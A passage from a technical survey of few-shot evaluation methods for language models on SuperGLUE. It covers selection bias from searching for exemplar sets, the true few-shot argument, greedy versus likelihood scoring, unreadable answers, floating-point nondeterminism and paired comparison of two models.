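| 20 | 11.3 | 5.2 |
| 56 | 9.1 | 6.5 |
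| 200 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| 3,270 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

With 20 validation questions, the winning set scores about 81.3% on them and 75.2% on new ones. A separate test set removes this six-point gap, which is due to luck, because its questions played no part in the choice. The remaining 5.2-point lead over a typical prompt, which scores 70%, is real, but achieving it takes a search with 20 extra labelled questions. If all sets were equally good ($A = 0$), the best of ten would lead by 4.9 points on CB's 56 questions and have no lead on new ones.

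Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022), in *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, measured the effect of choosing exemplars this way on GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and four exemplars. They drew ten sets, kept the one with the highest accuracy on 100 labelled questions, and tested it on other questions. Across four sentiment, topic and question-type tasks, none of them from SuperGLUE, mean accuracy rose from 59.6% with random sets to 72.5%. If accuracies were normally distributed, the spreads across seeds, from 5.4 to 14.7 points, would imply a gain of about 18 points, but the measured gain was 13. The normal formula overstates the gain when accuracies bunch up below a ceiling, and the spreads are rough estimates because they come from only five draws.

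*How Many Examples, and Which Ones* reports each model at its best shot count, which creates the same bias. Suppose six shot counts are equally good for a model, and the tester averages ten new draws at each. With a seed spread of 5 points, each mean has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the best of the six is on average 2.0 points too high. With a single draw per shot count, the excess is 6.3 points. A model with a spread of 1 point gains only 0.4 points with ten draws, so the less stable model again benefits more. Reusing the same exemplars at several shot counts makes the means move together and reduces the bias.

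Choosing the shot count on separate questions keeps a lucky choice from inflating the reported score. In CB, for example, a tester can choose it on the 250 labelled training cases and keep the 56 validation questions for the final score.

### Searching for one good set

Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, scored individual exemplars by how much they help on average. They took 400 training cases per task, built many random prompts with a balanced mix of labels, and measured the accuracy of each prompt on 200 validation questions. The influence of an exemplar is the mean accuracy of the prompts that contain it minus the mean accuracy of the prompts that don't. The final prompt uses the $k$ exemplars with the highest influence, and the researchers tested it on 500 other questions. (WSC had only 104 validation and 154 test questions.)

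Each exemplar appeared in at least 30 prompts on average. On RTE, with 12 exemplars per prompt, this requires about 1,000 prompts and 200,000 answers for one model. The scores are still noisy. If prompt accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the mean over 30 prompts has a standard error of 0.9, and the highest-scoring of 400 equally useful exemplars would appear to have an influence of about 2.7 points by chance.

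Four of the nine tasks came from SuperGLUE. Each cell below gives test accuracy with random exemplars, with the most influential exemplars, and with the "best set", which is the random prompt that did best on the validation questions.

| Model | BoolQ | RTE | WiC | WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6B | 61.7 / 62.1 / 65.0 | 56.2 / 50.4 / 59.2 | 51.9 / 55.3 / 51.7 | 48.5 / 49.7 / 52.7 |
| OPT, 6.7B | 68.2 / 67.7 / 69.1 | 55.4 / 62.7 / 57.5 | 51.7 / 53.2 / 50.7 | 49.4 / 52.9 / 50.9 |
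| LLaMA, 7B | 80.3 / 72.7 / 81.1 | 63.4 / 65.7 / 67.6 | 51.1 / 54.0 / 51.7 | 41.7 / 43.0 / 44.5 |

Influence gained 0.8 points on average over random exemplars in these twelve cells, but lowered LLaMA's BoolQ score by 7.6 points. Simply keeping the best prompt gained 1.9 points. Influence did better on the other tasks, most of which were multiple-choice, and had the better average rank over all nine tasks and seven models. The gains on SuperGLUE are small for such a large search, partly because the researchers shuffled the chosen exemplars again before testing, which discarded any benefit from a good order.

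A search can also select exemplars that lead a model to give the same answer whatever the question. Nguyen and Wong ranked each exemplar by the accuracy of a prompt that contained only that exemplar. On WSC, this method scored 61.7% (95 of 154 questions) with each of four models, probably because all four gave the same answer to every question. The method scored higher than selection by influence on WSC for all four models. With GPT-J, however, it scored exactly 50.0% on RTE and WiC, which is what a constant answer would score on these balanced subtasks.

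Zhang, Feng and Tan wanted a search that needs fewer labels. Their method, active selection, starts from unlabelled cases and chooses which to label and add to the prompt, one at a time. They trained a small network by reinforcement learning on 2,000 random four-exemplar prompts. For each candidate, the network receives the number of exemplars chosen so far, the probabilities GPT-2 gives to the labels, and how evenly those probabilities are spread. Its reward is the change in accuracy on 100 labelled questions from adding the exemplar to the prompt.

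On GPT-2, accuracy varied by more than 30 points across thirty random exemplar sets on every task. On the topic task, it still ranged from 32.7% to 79.6% after the researchers used validation questions to pick the best order for each set. A network trained to choose exemplars reached 71.6% when tested on the task it was trained on, against 59.6% for random exemplars, but keeping the best of ten random sets reached 72.5%. When the network trained on three tasks and chose from 1,000 unlabelled cases for a fourth, it reached 65.4%, against 63.5% for a method that reorders random exemplars without using any labels. The gains shrank to about one point on the smallest GPT-3 model and were mixed on larger ones.

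*Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2025) compared searched and hand-written exemplar sets on five reasoning tasks outside SuperGLUE. Its method, CASE, predicts a set's accuracy from how similar its exemplars are to 20 validation questions, and runs the model only on sets that look promising. With five exemplars, the searched set beat the hand-written one on all five tasks for both Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral scored 32.6% with the searched set and 22.4% with the hand-written one. Accuracy with hand-written exemplars is therefore not necessarily an upper bound on what a model can do.

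The researchers also tried each candidate set once on the validation questions and kept the best. With GPT-3.5, this scored 2 to 6 points below the full method on every task, which they attribute to overfitting the validation questions. With 20 questions, one lucky answer raises accuracy by 5 points. The reported standard deviations come from splitting the test questions into ten parts, so they don't measure how much repeating the search would change the result.

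### Retrieving exemplars for each question

Similarity retrieval gives each question its own exemplars. The simplest versions pick training cases that share many words with the question. Others turn every text into a vector with a separate language model and pick the cases whose vectors are closest to the question's. Trained retrievers also use feedback from the model that will answer the question.

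GenICL, a 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues, is trained to choose exemplars. For each training question, it tries candidate exemplars one at a time and records how probable the correct answer becomes. It then trains extra parameters to distinguish the most helpful candidates from the least helpful. The table shows the accuracy of LLaMA-7B with eight exemplars.

| Subtask | Random | Word overlap | SBERT vectors | E5 vectors | GenICL |
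|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 69.6 | 74.0 | 73.6 | 71.0 | 78.1 |
| RTE | 65.7 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 68.5 | 72.9 |
| MultiRC | 60.4 | 58.7 | 53.3 | 54.0 | 56.9 |
| COPA | 74.0 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 84.0 | 86.0 |

GenICL gained 7 to 12 points over random exemplars on three subtasks. On MultiRC, random exemplars beat every retriever, and GenICL did no better than a prompt without exemplars, which scored 57.0%. The paper does not report how much these results vary across seeds.

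GenICL's random baseline may be unusually weak because it drew from a pool that mixed all the paper's tasks, so most of its exemplars probably came from other tasks. Nguyen and Wong gave the same LLaMA-7B ten random exemplars from BoolQ itself and measured 80.3%, above GenICL's 78.1%. The two studies used different questions and prompts, but part of GenICL's gain on BoolQ may come simply from finding exemplars of the right task.

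*PULSE* (Hao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) selects exemplars using the model's internal activity. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Using 64 labelled questions and 32 exemplar sets for each, it identifies the features whose activity differs most consistently between helpful and unhelpful sets. Its retriever then gives these features more weight when it compares a question with the exemplars in the pool.

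They tested Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on four classification tasks, none from SuperGLUE. With four exemplars, mean accuracy rose from 67.0% with random exemplars to 77.3% with selected ones on Gemma, and from 74.3% to 80.8% on Llama. Choosing exemplars by plain word overlap reached 73.4% and 77.7%, so more than half of the gain did not depend on the model's internal features.

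Hao and colleagues also repeated their method with three seeds, each with new labelled questions and new candidate sets. The spread across seeds on the classification tasks was 1.1 to 2.6 points for Gemma and 0.7 to 1.8 for Llama. On restaurant reviews, Llama scored 81.8%, 78.9% and 78.9%. The main results use the 81.8%, which is above the best rival's 80.7%, but the mean of the three seeds is 79.9%, which is below it. Using the seed means instead of the main results, the average lead over the best rival across the four tasks falls from 1.8 points to 1.2 on Llama and grows from 2.7 to 3.6 on Gemma, though the rivals were run only once.

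### The true few-shot argument

Most of these searches use hundreds of labelled cases to choose a prompt that contains a dozen or fewer. Perez and colleagues argue that such results don't measure few-shot ability. Their argument has five premises:

1. A few-shot score should show what a person can achieve with only a few labelled cases.
2. Comparing prompts by their accuracy on labelled questions uses the information in those labels, so the questions count as part of the method's data.
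3. A person who had those questions could also train a model on them, so the fair rival is ordinary supervised training on the same total number of labelled cases.
4. A person who has only a few labelled cases must choose the prompt with those cases alone.
5. Choosing that way barely beats picking a prompt at random.

"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" concludes that earlier work overestimated what models can do with a few examples by tuning prompts on large validation sets. The paper calls the setting without extra labels "true few-shot learning" and the usual one "tuned few-shot learning".

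Their main experiment supports the fifth premise. They gave nine GPT models, with 82 million to 175 billion parameters, five labelled cases and up to 16 wordings of each prompt for retrieving facts. They chose a wording by cross-validation, using four of the cases as exemplars and the fifth as the question, and repeating this until each case had been the question. The chosen wordings closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average wording and the best one. For most models, the chosen wordings beat the average only about 56% of the time, and about 27% of the time they lowered accuracy by around 13%. Increasing the number of labelled cases to 40 did not consistently help.

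Cross-validation was also unreliable on RTE, CB and WiC, where there were only three or four wordings to choose from. Depending on model size, it beat the average wording 38 to 82% of the time on WiC and 1 to 83% on CB.

These experiments chose between wordings, not exemplar sets, but the fourth premise restricts the choice of exemplars even more. Someone who has eight labelled cases and puts all of them in the prompt can only change their order.

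The third premise also has some support on SuperGLUE. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned the small ALBERT model on 32 labelled cases with a method called ADAPET. It averaged 79.0% on BoolQ and 70.8% on RTE across 16 training settings. With Nguyen and Wong's best exemplar sets, chosen using 600 labelled cases, the three small models scored 65.0 to 81.1% on BoolQ and 57.5 to 67.6% on RTE. The test questions differ, but prompting these much larger models had no clear advantage over fine-tuning ALBERT.

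Tuning can also change which method looks best. ADAPET's published average over SuperGLUE was 77.3, with settings chosen on validation data, against 74.1 for an older method called PET. When Perez and colleagues chose two of ADAPET's settings by cross-validation, its average fell to 73.0, below PET's.

The main reply is that many users do have labelled data. An insurer that sorts claims with a small model may have several hundred labelled claims, and it needs to search for a prompt only once before using it on millions of new claims. For this insurer, the accuracy of the chosen prompt on claims held out from the search is more useful than the mean over random draws. Perez and colleagues accept that using more validation examples is the simplest approach when labels are easy to get, but add that training on them may work better. Training isn't an option for users who can't change the model's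 parameters or who need one model for many tasks.

The reply justifies searching for a prompt, but it doesn't justify comparing one model's score with a searched prompt to another model's average over random draws. Finding one good set and using it for every model isn't enough either. Across Nguyen and Wong's seven models, at most four exemplars per task were among the most or least helpful for all seven, so a set found with one model may give that model an advantage over the others.

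## Greedy decoding and the other ways of reading off an answer

Two testers can give the same model the same exemplars and question and record different answers if one searches the model's generated text for a label and the other compares the probabilities the model assigns to the allowed labels. The method of reading off the answer affects the average score, how much the score varies between exemplar sets, and whether a second run gives the same result.

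### The rules

Greedy decoding writes an answer one token at a time. Let $x$ be the prompt and $V$ the model's vocabulary.

1. The program appends the most probable next token, $t_j = \arg\max_{t \in V} P(t \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$.
2. It repeats this step until the model produces an end marker, the text reaches an agreed stopping point such as a line break, or the output hits a token limit.
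3. A parser, which is a short program that searches for an allowed answer, reads the text. Testers usually mark the question wrong if the parser finds nothing.

Label-likelihood scoring skips the writing. For a label $c$ made of tokens $c_1, \dots, c_m$, the tester computes

$$S(c) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(c_j \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1})$$

and takes the label with the highest $S(c)$. A long label multiplies more probabilities below 1, so it tends to lose. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) avoids the problem by giving all choices the same number of tokens. Other testers change the rule:

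- Length-normalised likelihood divides $S(c)$ by $m$.
- Unconditional normalisation divides the probability of the label after the full prompt by its probability after neutral text such as "Answer:", which offsets the advantage of common words.
- First-token scoring compares only the first tokens of the labels.

Beam search generates text, like greedy decoding, but it keeps several partial texts at each step and returns the complete text with the best overall score. Sampling picks each token at random according to its probability. A temperature setting sharpens or flattens these probabilities, and at temperature 0 sampling becomes greedy decoding.

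The RTE question about the swimming pool that opened in 1962 shows how far the rules can differ. Its hypothesis, that the pool opened in the 1960s, follows from the text. Suppose the labels are "entailment" and "not entailment", and that "not" and "entailment" are single tokens. The model gives "not" a probability of 0.40 as the next token, "entailment" 0.34, "The" 0.20 and everything else 0.06. After "not", it gives "entailment" 0.70. After the bare text "Answer:", the label "entailment" has a probability of 0.0001 and "not entailment" 0.00002.

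| Rule | Score of "entailment" | Score of "not entailment" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | first token 0.34 | first token 0.40 | not entailment |
| Label likelihood | 0.34 | 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 | entailment |
| Length-normalised (log per token) | −1.08 | −0.64 | not entailment |
| Unconditional normalisation | 3,400 | 14,000 | not entailment |
| First token only | 0.34 | 0.40 | not entailment |
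| Beam search, two beams, no length penalty | 0.34 | 0.28 | entailment |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 34% of runs | 28% of runs | varies |

The model is the same in every row, but only label likelihood and beam search give the right answer. In 38% of sampled runs, the model would write something else, such as a sentence beginning with "The", and its score would then depend on the parser.

Greedy decoding and label-likelihood scoring always give the same answer when every label is a single token, no other token is more probable than the best label, and the parser reads only the first token. With longer labels, they also always do so if the label that greedy decoding writes has a total probability above one half and no label is the beginning of another, because no other label can then be more probable. Even with one-token labels, the two methods can differ if the model gives probability to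 different spellings of a label. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.35, "False" 0.33 and "True" 0.25, greedy decoding writes "true", which most parsers accept as True, but scoring only the capitalised labels gives False.

### What GPT-3 did

Brown and colleagues scored GPT-3 on multiple-choice and two-label tasks by comparing the likelihoods of the options. They normalised by length on most tasks and used unconditional normalisation on three question-answering sets outside SuperGLUE, where it had helped on development data. For free-form answers they used beam search with four beams and a length penalty. These methods give one fixed answer per question, as greedy decoding does, but the resulting few-shot scores are not greedy results. Schick and Schütze describe WSC as the SuperGLUE subtask that needs free-form completion, and followed GPT-3 in treating it that way, so GPT-3's WSC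 scores probably came from beam search.

*Exploiting the Potential of Seq2Seq Models as Robust Few-Shot Learners* (2023) also scores SuperGLUE by likelihood, but without normalisation, and keeps greedy decoding for summarising and for turning data into text. Normalised and unnormalised likelihood give the same ranking on subtasks with one-token labels, but they can differ on ReCoRD, where the options are names of different lengths. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.10 and "Los" 0.08, and is 99% sure that "Angeles" follows "Los". Unnormalised likelihood ranks "Paris" first, by 0.10 to 0.079. Per-token likelihood ranks "Los Angeles" first, by 0.28 to 0.10, because its second token is easy to predict.

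### Written answers and likelihoods

The main argument for likelihood scoring is that it needs no parser. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, a 2026 set of advanced mathematics questions, uses it for this reason and because every option gets a fixed score. But an option's likelihood may not predict what the model would write.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested whether the option letter with the highest first-token probability matched the option chosen in the written answer for six instruction-tuned models. On survey questions, the two differed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion version. Much of the difference came from refusals to give an opinion, which SuperGLUE questions would seldom provoke. The results on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, are a better guide to SuperGLUE because MMLU questions have right answers.

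| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

For the smallest Llama, the two rules gave different answers to half the questions, but their accuracy differed by only 6 points. In many of these cases both answers were wrong, and in others each rule's correct answers offset the other's.

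These prompts contained no solved exemplars, but in one condition Wang and colleagues added a dummy question with the answer "C" to show the format. The first-token choice of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was then "C" about 85% of the time on the survey questions, compared with 32% when the prompt told it to begin with a letter. Its written answers stayed more evenly spread across the options. A bias toward the labels in the prompt can therefore distort first-token scores more than written answers.

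*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) examines why first tokens mislead. A model may put most of its probability on a conversational opening, leaving the label probabilities small and uninformative. The first token can also match a label by accident, as in "A possible answer could be C". The paper's remedy is to start the model's reply with a phrase such as "my answer is:" and then compare the labels. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, this raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter Ministral, 6.0 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 25.9 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Gemma 2's accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 72.1%, though a plain instruction about the format achieved nearly all of that gain, reaching 70.2%.

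A few-shot prompt that ends in "Answer:" tends to make a model without instruction tuning continue with a label. With a chat model, the evaluation program often wraps the whole prompt as the user's message, so the model starts a new reply and may open with a greeting. Testers who score a chat model by first tokens should check the total probability of the labels. If it is only a few per cent, the score is a poor guide to what the model would write.

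Scoring whole labels instead of first tokens usually changes accuracy less than scoring each option separately does. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), the whole-label and first-token methods differed by 2 to 3 points. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), which presents a set of healthcare exam questions, reports much lower scores when answers are chosen by likelihood than when the model is prompted to answer. It attributes part of the gap to the model never comparing the options when they are scored by likelihood.

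These gaps can narrow or widen as models get larger. Wang and colleagues found that larger chat models more often wrote the answer their first-token probabilities predicted, while *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) found that the gap between prompting and likelihood ranking widens with size. The second paper turns each option into a statement and ranks the statements by likelihood. This measures how natural each statement is to the model, without instructing it to choose. Larger models were much better at choosing, but their rankings improved less. The first comparison is more relevant to a small model on SuperGLUE, because the tester scores labels after a prompt that asks for one.

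### Answers that the parser cannot read

If written answers that the parser can't read count as wrong, a model's score is $ra$, where $r$ is the share of questions with a readable answer and $a$ is the accuracy on those questions. Suppose a model is right on 70% of its readable answers whichever exemplars it sees. If it answers in the expected format 95% of the time with one exemplar set and 80% of the time with another, its scores are 66.5% and 56%. The 10.5-point difference is exemplar variance in the reported score, but it comes entirely from how often the model follows the format.

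No source directly measures how SuperGLUE exemplars affect the share of answers a parser can read. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation affect yes/no judgements, shows that preceding text can change this share. The parser failed on 9.7% of replies in the baseline condition and on 6.3% to 7.4% after three kinds of conversation history. The failure rate was 7.1% over all 84,088 replies and 28.4% for one 30-billion-parameter model.

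Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, measured the effect of unreadable answers on BoolQ. They tested two small models that can write out reasoning before they answer, either with reasoning on and a limit of 512 tokens for reasoning and answer together, or with reasoning off and up to 1,500 tokens. Switching it off raised the accuracy of SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, from 76.7% to 84.1%, and that of Qwen3, with 1.7 billion, from 72.5% to 79.3%. Their analysis splits the gain exactly by whether each setting produced a readable answer:

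| Source of the change, in points | SmolLM3, 3B | Qwen3, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions readable only with reasoning off | +8.0 | +10.7 |
| Questions readable in both settings | −0.6 | −3.9 |
| Total | +7.4 | +6.8 |

The gain from turning reasoning off came from answers that the token limit had cut off or that the parser could not read. On questions that both settings answered readably, Qwen3 did better with reasoning on. The token limit was the problem, but a tester who saw only the totals might conclude that reasoning hurts a small model on BoolQ. Xu and Chen point out that the cut-off answers were not necessarily correct, since the model writes something different in each setting.

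Scoring only the readable answers doesn't solve the problem, because the score then depends on which questions the model happened to answer readably. In *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026), a model with about 1 billion parameters gave a readable answer to 28 of 100 questions and got 8 right, which is 8% overall and 28.6% of the readable ones. It is safer to report two scores, one counting every unreadable answer as wrong and the other counting every one as correct. Here those scores are 8% and 80%, a range so wide that the test shows almost nothing about what this model knows.

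A lenient parser can inflate scores. The same study's older grading code scored 22 models 2 to 13 points higher than its strict code. When a model answered with a wrong letter, the older code could pass the answer to a text-similarity step, which sometimes picked the correct option. In Wang and colleagues' survey data, simple string matching identified the chosen option 55% of the time, while a model trained on 1,000 labelled replies did so 99% of the time. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), which tests models on compressed language, does not report a gain in accuracy if the parser could read fewer than 95% of the uncompressed answers. This rule excluded 45 of its 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition.

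Greedy decoding can also produce unreadable text by getting stuck in repetition. Once a model has written the same phrase a few times, that phrase becomes the most probable continuation, and greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on six mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 53.6% with sampled answers and 38.7% with greedy ones. After further training on selected problems, greedy scores were 12 to 18 points lower than sampled ones. The spread between training seeds was 0.4–1.0 points with sampling and 2.7–9.6 points with greedy decoding.

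Jiang and colleagues blame endless repetition for the gap between greedy and sampled scores, but the token limit may account for part of it, because sampled answers could run to 32,768 tokens and greedy ones only to 12,288. Repetition also does not always reduce accuracy. When a second model, Qwen2.5-Math, worked through the training problems, about a fifth of its greedy solutions ended in a loop, yet its greedy and sampled scores after training were within 1.7 points of each other. On SuperGLUE, looping can be a problem only when the tester lets the model reason before it answers, because a model that answers "True" and stops cannot loop.

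### What greedy decoding does to the variance

With sampling, the same model can answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. Many testers choose greedy decoding because it removes this noise. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance, because much of the variance shifts to differences between questions, which further runs cannot reduce.

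In his first example, every question has two possible one-token answers, and $p$, the probability that the model gives to the correct one, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance of $p$ is 1/12. Sampling one answer adds variance of $p(1-p)$, which averages 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Greedy decoding scores 1 if $p$ is above one half and 0 otherwise, so half the questions score 1 and half score 0. The variance is again 1/4, but all of it is between questions. The last column shows the resulting standard error on a test with 56 questions, the size of CB, with the exemplars held fixed.

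| How the tester scores a question | Variance between questions | Sampling noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 1/12 | 1/6 | 6.7 points |
| Mean of four sampled answers | 1/12 | 1/24 | 4.7 points |
| The probability $p$ itself | 1/12 | 0 | 3.9 points |
| Greedy answer | 1/4 | 0 | 6.7 points |

Greedy decoding measures accuracy here at least as precisely as sampling one answer per question. Averaging over repeated sampled runs improves precision, but repeating a greedy run gives the same answers, so a greedy test needs more questions to become more precise. Scoring by $p$ is as precise as a greedy test with three times as many questions.

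In his second example, $p$ is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so the mean score under sampling is 2/3. Greedy decoding gets a question right whenever $p$ is above 1/2, which happens on $(1 - \tfrac12)/(1 - \tfrac13) = \tfrac34$ of the questions. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding therefore raises accuracy from 66.7% to 75% without any change in the model, and raises the variance between questions about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

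Like greedy decoding, label-likelihood scoring uses the model's probabilities to choose one answer, which is then marked right (1) or wrong (0). Only a score that keeps the probability avoids this rounding.

The rounding matters most when the exemplars change. On a subtask with two labels, a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 45% on every question scores 0% under greedy decoding, and with exemplars that raise this to 55% it scores 100%. For a less extreme case, suppose that 65% of the answers are "False", a majority share like that on WSC, and that a model with no skill gives "True" a probability between 40% and 60% on every question. One exemplar set multiplies the odds of "True" by 1.5 and another divides them by 1.5, a shift of 0.4 in log-odds either way. The model then answers "True" to every question with the first set and "False" to every question with the second,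 so its greedy accuracy is 35% with the first and 65% with the second, a 30-point difference. Scored by the probability of the correct label, it gets about 47% and 53%, a 6-point difference.

Contextual calibration is meant to undo this threshold shift, which especially affects small models because their weak preferences leave many questions near the boundary. A shift of 0.4 would change few answers from a model that gives 95% to its chosen label on most questions.

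Greedy decoding still has the advantages that it takes one run per question and needs no access to probabilities, which, as Biderman and colleagues note, many commercial services do not reveal. It can also be more accurate. In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), Phi-4's accuracy on a task of writing out expressions and reading them back fell from 35.7% at temperature 0 to 13.9% at temperature 1. On programming tasks, *EVALOOOP* (2025) found almost the same average result for greedy and sampled answers across 13 models, and chose greedy decoding because it is easier to reproduce.

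The choice between greedy accuracy and a probability-based score depends on what the tester wants to estimate. Miller makes an exception for a tester who wants to study the model at the lower temperature. A company that sorts messages with a small model will probably take the most probable label every time, so it needs to know the greedy accuracy, and the larger variance between questions is a real feature of that use. Someone comparing how well two exemplar sets convey the task learns more from the probabilities. The two scores measure different things, so a probability-based score cannot be compared with a published SuperGLUE accuracy.

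A tester who scores by probability also has to decide how to treat tokens that are not labels. In the swimming-pool example, the correct label has a probability of 0.34, or 0.55 after rescaling the two labels' probabilities to add up to 1. Using 0.34 penalises the model for the probability it gives to other tokens, while using 0.55 ignores that probability.

### Do greedy runs repeat exactly?

Greedy decoding involves no random choice, but two runs can still differ. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Between 1 and 2, the common 16-bit format BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds to 1. The order depends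 on the hardware and on the batch size, the number of prompts the program processes together. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this rounding difference can change which one greedy decoding picks.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy over the 12 runs, in percentage points, first in BF16 and then in the more precise 32-bit format FP32.

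| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench, easy (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 9.15 / 0 | 1.04 / 0.12 | 1.67 / 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama, 8B | 4.60 / 0 | 1.59 / 0.23 | 2.31 / 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7B | 1.71 / 0 | 0.83 / 0 | 0.79 / 0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | 1.92 / 0 | 0.94 / 0.13 | 1.00 / 0.25 |

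The reasoning models in the first two rows write thousands of tokens, so a rounding difference has many chances to change the text. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. The ordinary models vary by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run.

One changed token matters more in a long answer, because every later token depends on it. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), changing the batch size from 1 to 32 in BF16 made all three generated texts diverge within 14 tokens, after which most tokens differed. The prompts were chosen for the margin between the top two tokens, so this is not a typical rate. The same change never flipped a classification label when the model clearly preferred one label.

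Changing the batch size can change the text from greedy decoding, but does not always do so. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 produced the same greedy text for one prompt when it ran alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. In a batch of 8 copies, the text first differed at token 58. Because the experiment used only one prompt, it does not show how often such changes happen.

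Rounding is most likely to flip a one-word answer when the model gives the two labels nearly equal probability. Suppose rounding can flip an answer only if its log-odds are within 0.05 of zero, which means a split no wider than 51.2% to 48.8%. If the log-odds are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, rounding could flip at most 10% of the answers, while exemplars that shift every log-odds by 0.4 would flip 40%.

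A tester can get identical output by keeping everything fixed. Xu and Chen used a mode that makes the result independent of the batch, and every token matched when they repeated 800 calls for each of two models. On a different processor, 58% of one model's texts changed, although the study's conclusions did not. Hosted services are harder to control. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab that attributes most of their variation to changing load, which changes the batch size from one request to the next. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature 0 varied by double-digit percentages between runs, far more than Yuan and colleagues saw in ordinary models.

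Making outputs exactly repeatable slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its deterministic mode, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version. For one-word answers to a few hundred questions, the slowdown adds only minutes, and exact repetition lets a tester attribute any change between two draws to the exemplars.

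## Comparing two models and reporting the variance

Suppose a paper reports that a small model called Heron beats another called Plover on RTE, with 66% accuracy against 61%. The claim is true for the 277 questions and the exemplars in the prompt, because Heron got more answers right. A reader who wants to know whether Heron would also win on other entailment questions has to allow for question-sampling variance, and one who will use different exemplars has to allow for exemplar variance as well.

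A single draw can make a difference look much larger than it is. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) compared prompts with one exemplar to prompts with none on NExT-QA, a set of questions about videos. The exemplar raised accuracy by 16.1 points with one draw, but by an average of 5.9 points over five draws, with a seed spread of 6.8. The true gain could therefore be zero (p = 0.126, the probability of an average gain this large if exemplars made no difference).

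### Analysing the differences

A paired comparison gives both models the same questions and the same exemplar sets, and analyses the differences between their marks. The difference on question $i$ with set $s$ is 1 if only Heron is right, −1 if only Plover is right, and 0 otherwise. These differences split into the same parts as the marks of one model. Let $A_D$, $Q_D$ and $I_D$ be the variances of their exemplar-set effects, question effects and interactions. With $R$ shared sets, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is given by

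$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A_D}{R} + \frac{Q_D}{n} + \frac{I_D}{nR}.$$

Sharing questions usually makes $Q_D$ small, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Sharing exemplar sets removes only the part of the exemplar effect that the two models have in common:

$$A_D = A_H + A_P - 2r\sqrt{A_H A_P},$$

where $A_H$ and $A_P$ are the two models' exemplar variances and $r$ is the correlation between their exemplar-set effects. If each model has an exemplar standard deviation of 5 points, the standard deviation of the difference between them depends on $r$ as follows.

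| Correlation $r$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the difference, in points | 0 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 8.7 |

Separate draws for each model would also give 7.1 points, so sharing sets helps only if the correlation is positive. The correlation can be negative if, for example, Heron predicts "True" too often and Plover predicts "False" too often. A set that pushes both models toward "True" then lowers Heron's accuracy and raises Plover's.

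The evidence suggests that the correlation can be low. Lu and colleagues, for example, found that two sizes of GPT-3 did best with quite different exemplar orders. Messing measured a similar effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks in which a program called a harness runs each model. Some harnesses suited some models better than others, and this mismatch had a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

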